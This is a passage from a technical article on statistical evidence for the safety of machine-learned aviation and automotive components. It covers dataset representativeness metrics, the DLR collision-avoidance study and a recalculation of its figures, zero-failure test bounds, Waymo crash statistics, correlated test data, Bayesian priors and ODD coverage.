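where P is the target and Q is the distribution of the data. The divergence is 0 if the two are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetrical. With the target first, bins that should contain data but have very little dominate the sum, which suits a search for gaps. An empty bin would make the divergence infinite, so Stefani and colleagues give each empty bin a share of one in a million and rescale the rest. That choice affects the result. An empty bin that should hold 1% of the data adds 0.09 to the divergence, but it would add 0.16 if the substitute share were one in a billion.

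Cramér's V removes the effect of sample size from the chi-squared statistic:

V = √(χ²/n) = √( Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)² / pᵢ )

For the invented dataset with 2,000 approaches and three bins, V is √(5/2,000) = 0.05 and the KL divergence is 0.0013. Both values are the same with 20,000 approaches in the same proportions.

EASA sets no limits for either measure. Stefani and colleagues propose their own, which they describe as engineering guidance and not as regulatory limits:

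| Rating | KL divergence | Cramér's V | Suggested reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | below 0.05 | below 0.10 | Strong evidence of representativeness |
| Good | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.20 | Generally acceptable with a rationale |
| Moderate | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.30 | Collect more data where it is lacking |
| Poor | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.40 | Coverage argument weakened |
| Fail | 0.50 or more | 0.40 or more | Claim of representativeness at risk |

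The bands for V adapt conventions from behavioural science that were not designed with failure rates in mind. Suppose the invented detector's dataset follows its target exactly, except that it contains no approaches in fog at night on a wet runway. V is then 0.03 and the KL divergence is 0.006, so the dataset rates as excellent on both measures even though it lacks the condition that causes a third of all misses.

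Stefani and colleagues guard against this by requiring every bin to contain at least one item before either measure is applied. If a bin is empty, the parameter fails and the developer does not calculate the divergences. The rule is useful but lenient, since one item per bin satisfies it, and they propose replacing it with a minimum number of items per bin.

### The DLR collision-avoidance study

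Stefani and colleagues at DLR tried the whole procedure on two experimental neural networks in a study published in August 2026. One network advises a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, and the other advises a turn. The team demonstrated the method with data from earlier simulations that had a different purpose. Each run generated a random encounter starting about 55 seconds before the aircraft were closest, and the simulated aircraft followed the network's advice from about 30 seconds before that point. The team stored the state of the encounter at successive moments, which produced 1.97 million rows.

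The team based all the targets on expert knowledge and engineering assumptions because collecting real data or running dedicated simulations would have taken too long. They tested eight parameters and left out quantities that the simulations held constant, such as the aircraft's own speed in the horizontal system.

The chi-squared test rejected the match for every parameter. To find out why, Stefani and colleagues examined the time to closest approach in the vertical system, which they knew was almost uniform because of how they had set up the simulations. The test rejected the match by a wide margin with every number of bins they tried. With so many rows, it could detect departures too small to matter. They conclude that a test that cannot pass a well-matched parameter is useless as a criterion, and they are right for data on this scale. The rows also violate the test's assumption of independent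 draws, because successive moments of one encounter are closely related.

The team therefore relied on the other two measures. The last column below is a recalculation, explained after the table.

| Parameter | Target | Bins filled | KL divergence | V as printed | V recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Vertical system* | | | | | |
| Relative altitude | Normal | 89.65% | 1.0382 (fail) | 0.1682 (good) | 1.67 (fail) |
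| Own vertical rate | Normal | 64.35% | 1.5507 (fail) | 0.2357 (moderate) | 2.35 (fail) |
| Time to closest approach | Uniform | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.0013 (excellent) | 0.013 (excellent) |
| *Horizontal system* | | | | | |
| Distance to other aircraft | Uniform | 100% | 0.0236 (excellent) | 0.0212 (excellent) | 0.21 (moderate) |
| Bearing | Uniform | 99.41% | 1.1164 (fail) | 0.2782 (moderate) | 2.77 (fail) |
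| Relative heading | Uniform | 95.29% | 1.1599 (fail) | 0.5563 (fail) | 5.54 (fail) |
| Other aircraft's speed | Uniform | 100% | 0.0444 (excellent) | 0.0202 (excellent) | 0.088 (excellent) |
| Time to closest approach | Uniform | 100% | 0.0019 (excellent) | 0.0060 (excellent) | 0.060 (excellent) |

The relative altitude data span 93% of the permitted range and fill most of the bins, but most of the data points lie within 500 feet of zero, whereas the target distribution spreads over 2,800 feet in each direction.

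On the printed figures, the KL divergence fails relative altitude and Cramér's V rates it good. Stefani and colleagues attribute such disagreements to the empty bins, which inflate the KL divergence. But the printed V cannot be correct under the paper's own formula. The total variation distance between two distributions,

TV = ½ · Σ |qᵢ − pᵢ|

is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of bins. A standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) shows that it cannot exceed V/2. A V of 0.168 would therefore mean that no range of altitudes has a share in the data more than 8.4 percentage points away from its share in the target. Suppose that 90% of the data lie within 500 feet of zero, an illustrative figure. The target would then have to place at least 81% of its probability there as well. A normal distribution that narrow puts practically nothing beyond 2,000 feet, which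 contradicts the description of a target spread over the whole range. With empty bins set to one in a million, a V of 0.168 would also keep the KL divergence below about 0.4, and the paper gives 1.04.

The paper's discussion section suggests an explanation. It describes V as normalised by both the sample size and the degrees of freedom, although the formula divides only by the sample size. If the calculation also divided by the degrees of freedom, the printed V for a parameter with 100 bins must be multiplied by √99, or about 9.9, to match the formula. For relative altitude, that gives 1.67, which clearly fails.

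The results for time to closest approach support this explanation. Under the formula, the printed V of 0.0013 implies a χ² of about 3 even if all 1.97 million rows count, but with 100 bins the test rejects a match only above about 123. Undoing the extra division gives a χ² of about 330, which is consistent with the rejection the team reported. The results for distance to the other aircraft also support it. For small differences, the KL divergence is roughly V²/2, which is 0.022 for the recalculated V and 0.0002 for the printed one, and the reported divergence is 0.0236. The results for the other aircraft's speed, for which the team used 20 bins, are inconsistent both with and without the extra division, so there may be a further error. The shares of filled bins are also odd because some are not whole percentages, as shares of 100 bins must be.

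If the recalculated values are right, the two measures agree on all four parameters that have empty bins. They disagree instead on the distance to the other aircraft, whose rating drops from excellent to moderate. Under the paper's criterion, those four parameters fail whichever V is correct. With the recalculated V, the distance would also fail if the developer required a rating of good or better. Anyone adopting these thresholds should first recompute V from the counts.

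The parameters that pass provide little evidence about air traffic. Each simulation started at about the same time before the closest point and recorded at a fixed rate, so the times to closest approach were almost certain to be nearly uniform. The comparison also covers only the rows inside the ODD, which extends from 0 to 40 seconds, although the recorded times span nearly four times that interval. The failures are equally hard to interpret. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that realistic encounters concentrate near small relative altitudes and that their normal target was probably too broad, so the simulated data may be closer to reality than the target is. They recommend replacing the assumed targets with distributions from surveillance data.

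### When every parameter matches and the combinations do not

Each of the eight comparisons in the DLR study covers only one parameter. A dataset could score perfectly on every parameter and still have large errors in how the parameters combine. The next table shows this for the invented detector, using two parameters: whether there is fog, and whether the approach is at night on a wet runway. In each cell, the first number is the count per 10,000 real approaches and the second is the count in a dataset of 10,000.

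| Invented example: operation / dataset | Night and wet runway | All other approaches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 10 / 0 | 490 / 500 | 500 / 500 |
| No fog | 290 / 300 | 9,210 / 9,200 | 9,500 / 9,500 |
| Total | 300 / 300 | 9,700 / 9,700 | 10,000 / 10,000 |

The totals agree exactly, so any test that checks only fog, or only wet runways at night, gives a perfect result. But the dataset contains no approach with both fog and a wet runway at night.

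Testing the four inner cells together reveals the gap with only some measures. V is 0.03 and the KL divergence is 0.006, both excellent. The chi-squared statistic is 10.6, above the 5% limit of 7.8 for four cells, so the test that DLR discarded detects the gap. DLR's rule against empty bins would also detect it if the developer applied the rule to combinations. Measures of the overall difference give a rare condition little weight because they depend on how often the condition occurs, not how often the component fails in it.

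Stefani and colleagues' test of representativeness does not cover the joint distribution. They then check whether combinations of parameters appear in the data at all, but a combination that appears can still occur far too often or too rarely. The companion paper, *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), covers this second check.

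If a combination is missing, the developer adds examples of it and then has to repeat the test of representativeness, because the new data have changed the proportions. The added examples can make the dataset fail that test. Dataset B, with 500 approaches in each of the four conditions, gives by far the better picture of the rare condition but fails both measures, with a KL divergence of 0.77 and a V of about 8. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping a random sample for the overall rate and a separate collection for rare conditions. With a stratified dataset, the developer can test representativeness within each condition, for example by checking whether the 500 foggy approaches come from the right mix of airports.

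### Images and other high-dimensional data

Bins work for altitude or speed but not for the pixels of an image. A developer can describe each image by a few parameters and test those, but EASA warns that this check may be too shallow. Its example is image backgrounds, which nobody could list in full.

Two-sample tests check whether the dataset and a second sample could have come from the same distribution, without using the list. Ideally, the second sample is drawn at random from operation. It needs no labels, so the developer of the hypothetical runway detector could use images from ordinary flights without marking the runway in them.

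One version of the test trains a classifier, separate from the component, to tell which of the two samples an image came from. The developer mixes equal numbers of images from each sample, trains the classifier on part of the mixture, and scores it on the rest. If the two distributions are identical, the classifier can beat 50% only by luck. With 2,000 independent test images, luck would typically move the score 1.1 percentage points from 50%, so a score of 53% is good evidence of a difference. An accuracy of *a* implies that the total variation distance between the distributions is at least about 2*a* − 1, which is 6% for a score of 53%. The developer can then look at the images that the classifier identified most confidently to see how the samples differ.

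Another version measures similarity. The developer picks a function k that gives a high value to similar images and a low value to dissimilar ones, and calculates

MMD² = (average k within sample 1) + (average k within sample 2) − 2 × (average k between the samples)

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the similarity of images from different samples with the similarity of images from the same sample. If both samples come from the same distribution, these similarities are on average equal, and the result is close to zero. The developer estimates how far from zero the result could be by chance by shuffling the images between the two samples many times and recalculating it each time. Images from the same flight have to stay together in each shuffle, as they do when the data is split into training and test sets.

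Both versions can raise false alarms and miss real gaps. A classifier may separate the samples perfectly because one camera compresses its images differently, even though that might not affect the detector. It may also miss a rare condition. If fog at night on a wet runway makes up 0.1% of operating images and is the only thing missing from the reference dataset, the best possible classifier would score 50.05%, and no practical number of images would distinguish that from chance. Many methods first use a trained network to reduce each image to a shorter list of numbers. This makes the comparison manageable, but the test can't detect any difference that the network discards.

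EASA and Daedalean proposed a more general scheme in their first joint report, in 2020, and EASA's guidance takes it up as the distribution discriminator framework. The discriminator is any function D that takes a dataset and returns the probability that the dataset is in-distribution, meaning that it follows the intended distribution. It has to satisfy two requirements:

1. For datasets that follow the intended distribution, D returns a high probability.
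2. For datasets that do not, D returns a low probability.

A function could meet the first requirement alone by approving everything, or the second alone by rejecting everything. The framework does not depend on the type of data or on how D works, so D could be a chi-squared test, a two-sample test or a neural network. EASA does not specify the details, which depend on the use case and the required statistical significance. It notes that D is easy to verify because this requires only unlabelled data from inside and outside the distribution.

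That seems optimistic about the second requirement. The developer of the invented detector can check that D rejects images of snow-covered runways or images from a different camera. These checks show little about whether D would detect a shortage of approaches into low sun if nobody thought to collect a dataset with that fault. The first requirement is also a problem because it needs datasets already known to follow the intended distribution, which the developer usually can't establish independently for images.

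### What the MLEAP project found

EASA commissioned a broader comparison of methods in MLEAP, a two-year research project by Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. The final report, EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), gives the contractors' opinions and does not bind the agency. The consortium identified more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness, and reviewed over 80 references. It tried the most promising methods on small practice datasets, then larger familiar ones, and finally three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding aircraft damage in images, and collision avoidance for drones.

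EASA's guidance describes three methods that the project selected at its halfway stage. A graph-based analysis follows combinations of features through a branching diagram and shows which patterns account for a quarter, half or three quarters of the data. Unlike the DLR tests, it can reveal an imbalance between combinations, but only for data with a manageable number of named features. An entropy-based analysis looks for regions of the data so complex that the dataset probably contains too few examples of them. The third method measures the similarity between individual items in two datasets, such as the training and test sets. However, two sets from the same collection flights can closely resemble each other and share the same gaps.

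In the final results, the methods produced useful information about tables of numbers and images, but nothing helpful about numerical representations of speech. Most of the methods had been designed for other purposes and did not measure completeness or representativeness directly. None could isolate even some of the roughly fifteen factors, so a developer who gets a poor score cannot tell from it whether to collect more data, redefine the ODD or correct the labels. The consortium called the information from all the methods "fuzzy" and concluded that it needs rigorous expert analysis. It also found that no single method or tool was enough for any one problem.

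The consortium recommends using both the ODD, which specifies in advance what data the developer should collect, and the trained model's performance, which shows afterwards where the data were inadequate. The model's performance can expose a gap that no comparison of distributions would reveal. If the invented detector does unusually badly on approaches that have nothing in common in the recorded parameters, the developer can look at the images and may find that the sun was low in all of them. The developer should do this with the validation set, to keep the test set independent.

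## What a failure rate measured on a representative sample can prove

The number of approaches in a test limits how low a failure rate the test can support, even when the sample is perfect. In a perfect sample, the approaches are independent, drawn at random from real operation and correctly labelled, and they cover every condition that matters. The limit remains even if nobody has changed the detector since the draw and operation stays the same afterwards.

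### The zero-failure bound

If a component fails with probability p on each trial, the probability that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim a rate below 1 in 1,000, the developer needs so many trials that a component at or above that rate would probably fail at least once. If the developer accepts a 5% chance of being fooled, the condition is 0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives

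n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

If 2,995 independent trials produce no failures, they support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. For small rates, the number of failure-free trials needed is about n = 3/p, where p is the rate to be ruled out, so a requirement ten times stricter needs ten times as many trials. If one trial fails, the developer needs about 4,740 trials in total to support the same 1 in 1,000 claim, and if two fail, about 6,290.

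The 95% describes the test. A component with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would pass 5% of the time, but that doesn't mean a component that passed has a 95% chance of having a rate below 1 in 1,000.

A component that meets its requirement can still fail the test. The invented runway detector misses 6 runways in 10,000 approaches, which is within its limit of 10, but it has only a 17% chance of completing 2,995 approaches without a miss. A test of 10,000 approaches would typically produce 6 misses, and the upper 95% limit on the detector's rate would then be 11.8 in 10,000, above the allowed 10. For an 87% chance of showing that the detector meets its requirement, the developer needs about 40,000 approaches and can accept up to 29 misses.

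### One failure in a billion hours

The usual limit for the most severe failures in civil aviation, those that could destroy the aircraft, is one per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this demand is not absurd, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But by the zero-failure formula, demonstrating this rate takes about 3 billion failure-free hours of operation, or some 340,000 years for a single test unit.

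Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), looked for ways around this number. Their example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. If 10,000 copies were tested at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average, and they doubt anyone can afford to test more than about ten copies of such an expensive system.

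Butler and Finelli then tried reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the failures that programmers find and fix during testing. In one experiment, the first program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% over six bugs. They extended the trend for all six programs in the experiment down to the required rate. Waiting for the last necessary bug to appear would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system, where nearly twelve times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. Common bugs tend to appear first, and the rarer ones that remain take longer to find, while fixing each one reduces the failure rate less.

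Faster testing helps in principle. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a day could demonstrate the same reliability in 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. A learned component can often process recorded data faster than real time too, but running the hypothetical detector a thousand times on the same recorded approach produces only one trial, and new recordings arrive only as fast as aircraft land. Simulation can supply more approaches. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *“Validation of ultra-high dependability…” – 20 years on*, accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, but warn that confidence then depends on whether the test equipment and the program that judges the answers are trustworthy.

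Their 1993 paper also answers the question that the 95% leaves open, namely how likely the system is to keep working. They use Bayesian inference, which starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. For an observer who starts with no idea of the rate, the probability of surviving another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If an observer starts without a strong belief about the failure rate, 1,000 hours without failure imply a 50% chance of another 1,000. The observer must see a billion failure-free hours to have an even chance of a billion more. An observer who starts with a strong belief can test for less time, but the conclusion then depends almost entirely on that belief. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants a median time to failure of a million hours must essentially have believed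 in that figure beforehand.

Neither paper shows that statistical testing is useless. Later writers often credit Littlewood and Strigini with a fixed limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, but in 2011 they denied having set one. The lowest failure rate that testing can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing its developer can pay for. The invented detector's requirement of one failure in 1,000 approaches is well within what testing can demonstrate.

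Aviation has so far avoided the problem for ordinary software because its guidelines deliberately leave out failure probabilities and instead demand stricter development practices for software whose failure would do more harm (Pai, 2025, *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*). Pai expects regulators to require numerical targets for learned components. If regulators do, Butler and Finelli's 1993 arithmetic will apply more directly to neural networks than it did to the software they were writing about.

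### What 271 million miles of driving support

Road vehicles have a less extreme target because the standard is the safety record of human drivers. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) calculates how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate a death rate below 1.09 per 100 million miles, the American rate in 2013. The zero-failure formula gives 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same cars.

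Ten years later, one fleet has almost reached the smaller figure. In September 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, published an analysis of its driverless travel in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. According to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), the total was 271.3 million miles at the end of June and grows by about 50 million a quarter. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, while the company estimates a rate of 3.77 for human drivers on the same streets.

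The event counts below are calculated from the published rates and differences. The ranges are 95% intervals that account for random variation in Waymo's crash counts but not for errors in the human benchmark.

| Claim | Events in 271.3 million miles | Is the mileage sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers | About 182, against 1,023 expected | Yes: a reduction of 79% to 85% |
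| Fewer crashes with serious injury or death | About 3, against 58 expected | Yes: a reduction of 85% to 99% |
| Fewer deaths | At least 1, against about 3 at the 2013 national rate | No |
| A dangerous failure less than once in a billion hours | Not reported | No: even a perfect record would support only about one in 3.6 million hours |

The last row assumes an average of 25 miles per hour. The death in the row above it comes from federal crash reports. According to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell, and died after another car hit him. The robotaxi may well have done nothing wrong, but the death is counted because the human rate also includes deaths that the driver could not have prevented. With one death in 271.3 million miles, the upper 95% limit on the death rate is about 1.75 per 100 million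 miles, well above the national rate. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

For injuries, the human benchmark is now a bigger source of doubt than the number of miles. Waymo builds it from police reports and adjusts it upward for unreported injury crashes, a correction that Clubic puts at 32%. Without the correction, the reported 82% reduction in injury crashes would still be about 75%. The comparison leaves out freeways, and Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* adds that it cannot match the time of day and that the five areas have practically no snow. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that Waymo compares new cars full of sensors with an average human-driven fleet that includes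 old cars, so some of the benefit may come from automatic emergency braking.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, supports the main result. It examined 50 million of Waymo's miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile and 68% fewer crashes overall than human drivers had, Clubic reports. In Austin, however, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, so a good average across five cities does not establish a good rate in each.

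The record also covers more than one system. The miles go back to 2019, and Waymo is now introducing its sixth generation of hardware and software. Using all of them as evidence for the current version means assuming that no update made the system worse. Littlewood and Strigini consider this assumption unsafe for critical software, because a faulty fix can raise the failure rate by any amount, and they see no way to rule that out except by running the software for a long time after the fix. The same applies to a retrained network. The record also doesn't show how often any single learned component fails. A pedestrian detector may regularly miss people without causing a crash, if another sensor detects them or the car was going to stop anyway.

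### When 100,000 frames count as 100

The formulas so far require independent trials, and video frames are not independent. Suppose the developer of the hypothetical detector tests it on 100,000 frames from 50 approaches, 2,000 frames from each. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors on two frames from the same approach: 0 if a miss on one frame carries no information about the other, and 1 if the detector always misses both or neither. With m frames per approach and n frames in total, the effective sample size is

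n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

This is the number of independent frames that would estimate the miss rate equally well. With ρ = 0.5,

n_eff = 100,000 / (1 + 1,999 × 0.5) ≈ 100

If the developer treats the frames as independent and finds no misses, the zero-failure formula gives an upper limit of 1 in 33,000 on the miss rate. With an effective sample of 100, the limit is about 1 in 34.

Each approach contributes at most the equivalent of 1/ρ independent frames, or 2 in this example, however fast the camera records. To reach an effective sample of 2,995, the developer therefore needs about 1,500 approaches, or more if approaches on the same day at the same airport tend to fail together.

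The correlation between errors also can't be estimated from a test in which the detector made none. The developer can avoid having to estimate it by counting approaches instead of frames, and the requirement is usually about approaches anyway. Fifty approaches without a miss support a miss rate below about 6% per approach.

### How a test set wears out

Choosing the version with the fewest misses of 20 on one test set understates the miss rate and also weakens the zero-failure bound. If each version has a true miss rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 and their misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through 2,995 approaches without a miss is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, compared with 5% for a single version.

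The correction is cheap if the developer fixes all 20 versions in advance. Dividing the permitted 5% by 20 gives

n ≥ ln(20 / 0.05) / 0.001 ≈ 6,000

so twenty candidates need only about twice as many approaches as one.

In practice, each result influences the next version, so the test needs many more approaches. Even if an independent tester reports only "pass" or "fail", the developer may build a different version after each possible sequence of answers. Twenty rounds can lead to about a million possible versions, and the bound has to hold for all of them, including those the developer never builds. This requires about 17,000 approaches. If the tester reports the exact number of misses, there are more possible versions and the test has to be larger still. If the developer retrains on the missed images, the test set has become training data.

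A developer can therefore keep a test set useful for longer by limiting the information released from it. In practice, an independent group can hold the data, limit the number of tests, and report only pass or fail.

### Generalisation bounds

Training is an extreme case of the same problem, because the learning algorithm uses the training data millions of times. This is why the generalisation bounds that EASA asks for can be so loose when developers calculate them from training data.

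Pai, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, uses a simple one called Hoeffding's inequality. For a component fixed before the draw, the measured error rate will be within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of independent items is at least

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Pai's example is a network that detects no-entry signs while an aircraft taxis. The network is allowed to miss the sign in at most 12.4% of images, and Pai sets a stricter target of 10% for testing. He takes half the difference between the two rates, 0.012, as the tolerance ε and sets δ to 0.001. The test then needs 26,393 independent images, which is a realistic number to collect. Pai calls this number pessimistic because the inequality holds for any distribution and any error rate. A normal approximation at a 10% error rate gives about 6,800 images.

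Hoeffding's inequality is far looser when errors are rare. Supporting a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 after a test without failures takes about 1.5 million trials with Hoeffding's inequality, but only 2,995 with the exact calculation.

The formula as written cannot also set the size of the training set, although Pai suggests that it can. The developer chose the trained network after seeing the training data, so the bound has to cover every network that training could have produced. If there are N such networks, ln(2/δ) becomes ln(2N/δ). A small network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings. With Pai's tolerance, the bound then requires about 77 billion independent training images.

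Bounds that count only the networks training is likely to reach can be much tighter. They still assume independent data from the operating distribution, so they don't solve the sampling problems.

### Adding prior evidence

Before the test, a developer usually has some reason to expect a good result, based on the training process, earlier products and reviews. Bayesian inference can take this evidence into account. But an ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify one in such detail.

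Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The developer states one belief, for example a probability θ that the miss rate is at most some good value ε, and the method assumes the least favourable prior distribution consistent with it. That distribution places all of θ at exactly ε, and the rest just above the rate p that the developer must rule out, where a bad component has the best chance of passing unnoticed. After n trials without failure, the confidence that the rate is no higher than p is at least

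θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [ θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ ]

Suppose p is 1 in 1,000 and ε is 1 in 10,000 for a hypothetical new detector. A developer who is 90% sure beforehand that the detector's miss rate is no worse than ε needs 830 approaches without a miss to be 95% confident that it is no worse than p. A developer who is only 50% sure needs 3,270, which is more than the zero-failure test requires, although the two kinds of confidence are not quite comparable.

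The saving is justified only if the 90% belief is well founded. If it isn't, and the detector's true rate is 2 in 1,000, twice the limit, the detector has a 19% chance of passing the shorter test, compared with a 0.25% chance of passing 2,995 approaches.

Littlewood and Strigini show how hard it is to justify such a belief from a track record. If a development method has succeeded in all n of its earlier uses, and the observer started with no opinion of it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). To justify a probability of 90%, the developer would need eight earlier detectors, all built in a similar way and known to miss no more than 1 runway in 10,000. Showing this would take about 30,000 approaches without a miss for each detector. The calculation also depends on the new detector being the same kind of product as the earlier ones, and nobody has a good measure of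 how similar two networks are when their training data differ.

For ordinary software, a developer can assign some prior probability to the program containing no dangerous fault, which is what proofs and code reviews are meant to show. Littlewood and Strigini recommended treating the evidence this way in 2011. This does not suit a network that finds runways in images, because everyone expects it to make some errors. Experience also gives reason to doubt expert judgement. In a June 2025 talk, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini started from how often expensive analyses lead to false claims that accidents are improbable enough to permit operation. Conservative Bayesian inference is still useful because it makes the developer write the prior belief down, so the authority can challenge that belief and see how much of the confidence comes from it.

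### From component errors to system hazards

A learned component can miss something without causing an accident. The safety requirement applies to a hazard, such as an aircraft entering a closed taxiway, and engineers derive a tolerable error rate for the component from that requirement. Pai does this for the sign detector, which is part of a system that warns pilots when they approach a prohibited area.

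A missing warning has minor consequences because the pilots are also looking out of the window, and aviation rules allow such a failure once in 1,000 flight hours. Pai takes over an earlier analysis that allots the learned component a share of 4 failures in 10,000 flights. He halves this because an average flight passes two no-entry signs, which leaves 2 in 10,000 for each taxi operation. The component takes 12 images as it approaches a sign and confirms the detection if the network finds the sign in at least 6. It therefore fails if the network misses 7 or more. If the misses are independent and each image has miss probability p, the probability of failure is

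P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. This reaches 2 in 10,000 at p = 0.124, and at Pai's target of 0.1 it is about 5 in 100,000. A network that misses one image in ten thus appears to be good enough for a system that may fail only once in 5,000 operations.

The result depends almost entirely on the images being independent, and Pai acknowledges that successive images are not. In the extreme case, the network misses all 12 images in a tenth of operations, perhaps because of glare on the sign, and none in the others. Its miss rate per image is still 10%, but the component fails in 10% of operations, 500 times the permitted rate. Pai argues that he assumes independence only to set the requirements, and that developers must verify them on realistic, correlated data. This is right for the requirement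 on whole operations, which is the one that matters, but a network can meet the requirement per image and still fail that one. The developer therefore has to test complete operations, and by the zero-failure formula that takes about 15,000 of them without a failure. Pai's calculation also leaves out false alarms.

A test of fifteen thousand taxi operations is feasible, and it can be that small because safety depends mostly on the pilots. Giving a learned component a role where its failure has minor effects does more to make the evidence obtainable than any of the statistical methods above.

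Engineers can also add a second component to catch the errors of the first. Butler and Finelli calculate the benefit for three programs that vote on each output and that each fail on one input in a million. If the programs fail independently, two of them fail together on about 3 inputs in a trillion. At one input a second, the system then has about a 1 in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. If the failures are not independent, that chance could be as high as 1 in 100.

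Experiments give little support for the assumption that versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli cite one by Knight and Leveson, in which programmers wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification and the experimenters ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini point out that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, the next is more likely to fail on it too, even if no mistakes were copied.

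The invented runway detector shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the developer installs a second detector that has the same miss rates in each condition, and that within each condition the two fail independently. Multiplying the overall rates, 0.0006 × 0.0006, predicts that both will miss in about 1 approach in 2.8 million. The correct calculation squares the miss rate within each condition and then takes the average:

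(0.80 × 0.0001²) + (0.15 × 0.0005²) + (0.049 × 0.005²) + (0.001 × 0.2²) ≈ 0.000041

Both detectors miss on the same approach about once in 24,000 approaches, more than 100 times as often as multiplying their separate miss rates would predict, and 97% of these double misses happen in fog at night on a wet runway. Two networks trained on the same images would probably do worse. A second source that does not rely on light, such as satellite navigation, is a better choice because fog does not affect it, though it can fail in other ways.

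A modest test cannot show whether two redundant components fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million. A century of testing would probably produce no joint failure, and the team might wrongly conclude that the programs were independent and failed together only once in 10 billion hours. To use redundancy in a safety case, the developer needs either enough trials to measure the joint failure rate directly or a physical reason why the two components should not fail in the same conditions.

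## Why rare and unseen conditions escape coverage

Developers look for gaps in a dataset by dividing the ODD into conditions and checking that each one has data. This check works only for conditions that somebody has named, and as more are named, their combinations soon outnumber the examples in any dataset.

### Combinations of named conditions

Choosing one bin for each ODD parameter defines a cell, or hypercube. Ten parameters with five bins each give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 cells. Dataset A contains 2,000 random approaches for the invented runway detector, so it could fill at most 0.02% of the cells.

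*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* works through a real case, DLR's experimental network that advises pilots to climb or descend. The network has five inputs: the other aircraft's relative altitude (100 bins), the vertical rates of the two aircraft (32 bins each), the seconds left until they are closest (60) and the previous advice (9). That makes 55,296,000 cells. The DLR team reduced them to 192,000 by ignoring the previous advice and holding the other aircraft's vertical rate fixed. It then removed cells in which the aircraft are too far apart in altitude to collide in the time left. With τ seconds to go and a maximum vertical rate of 3,200 feet per minute, an altitude difference matters only up to

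h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3·τ) feet

where 1,500 feet is the edge of the ODD and 100 feet is the vertical limit for a near miss. The team also removed cells in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically, which left 76,416.

The dataset had 1.97 million rows, an average of more than ten for each of the 192,000 cells, but it filled only 6,455 cells (3.36%) because successive moments of similar encounters fall in the same cells. Of the 76,416 remaining cells, it filled 2,001 (2.62%). The team's program lists the empty cells so that engineers can simulate encounters to fill them and repeat the count.

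Leaving out the diverging encounters seems unwise. Suppose an aircraft is descending away from traffic above it, and the network wrongly advises a climb. The danger begins in a cell that the team removed as non-critical, so nobody has to test for that error. A cell also counts as covered once it contains a single row. The team acknowledges that this shows only that somebody tested there, not that the network gave the right advice.

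Testers of ordinary software avoid the explosion of cells by asking for less. They require every combination of values of any *t* parameters to appear at least once, whatever the other parameters are doing. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines the *t*-way coverage of a dataset as

coverage = (*t*-way combinations that appear in the data) / (all valid *t*-way combinations)

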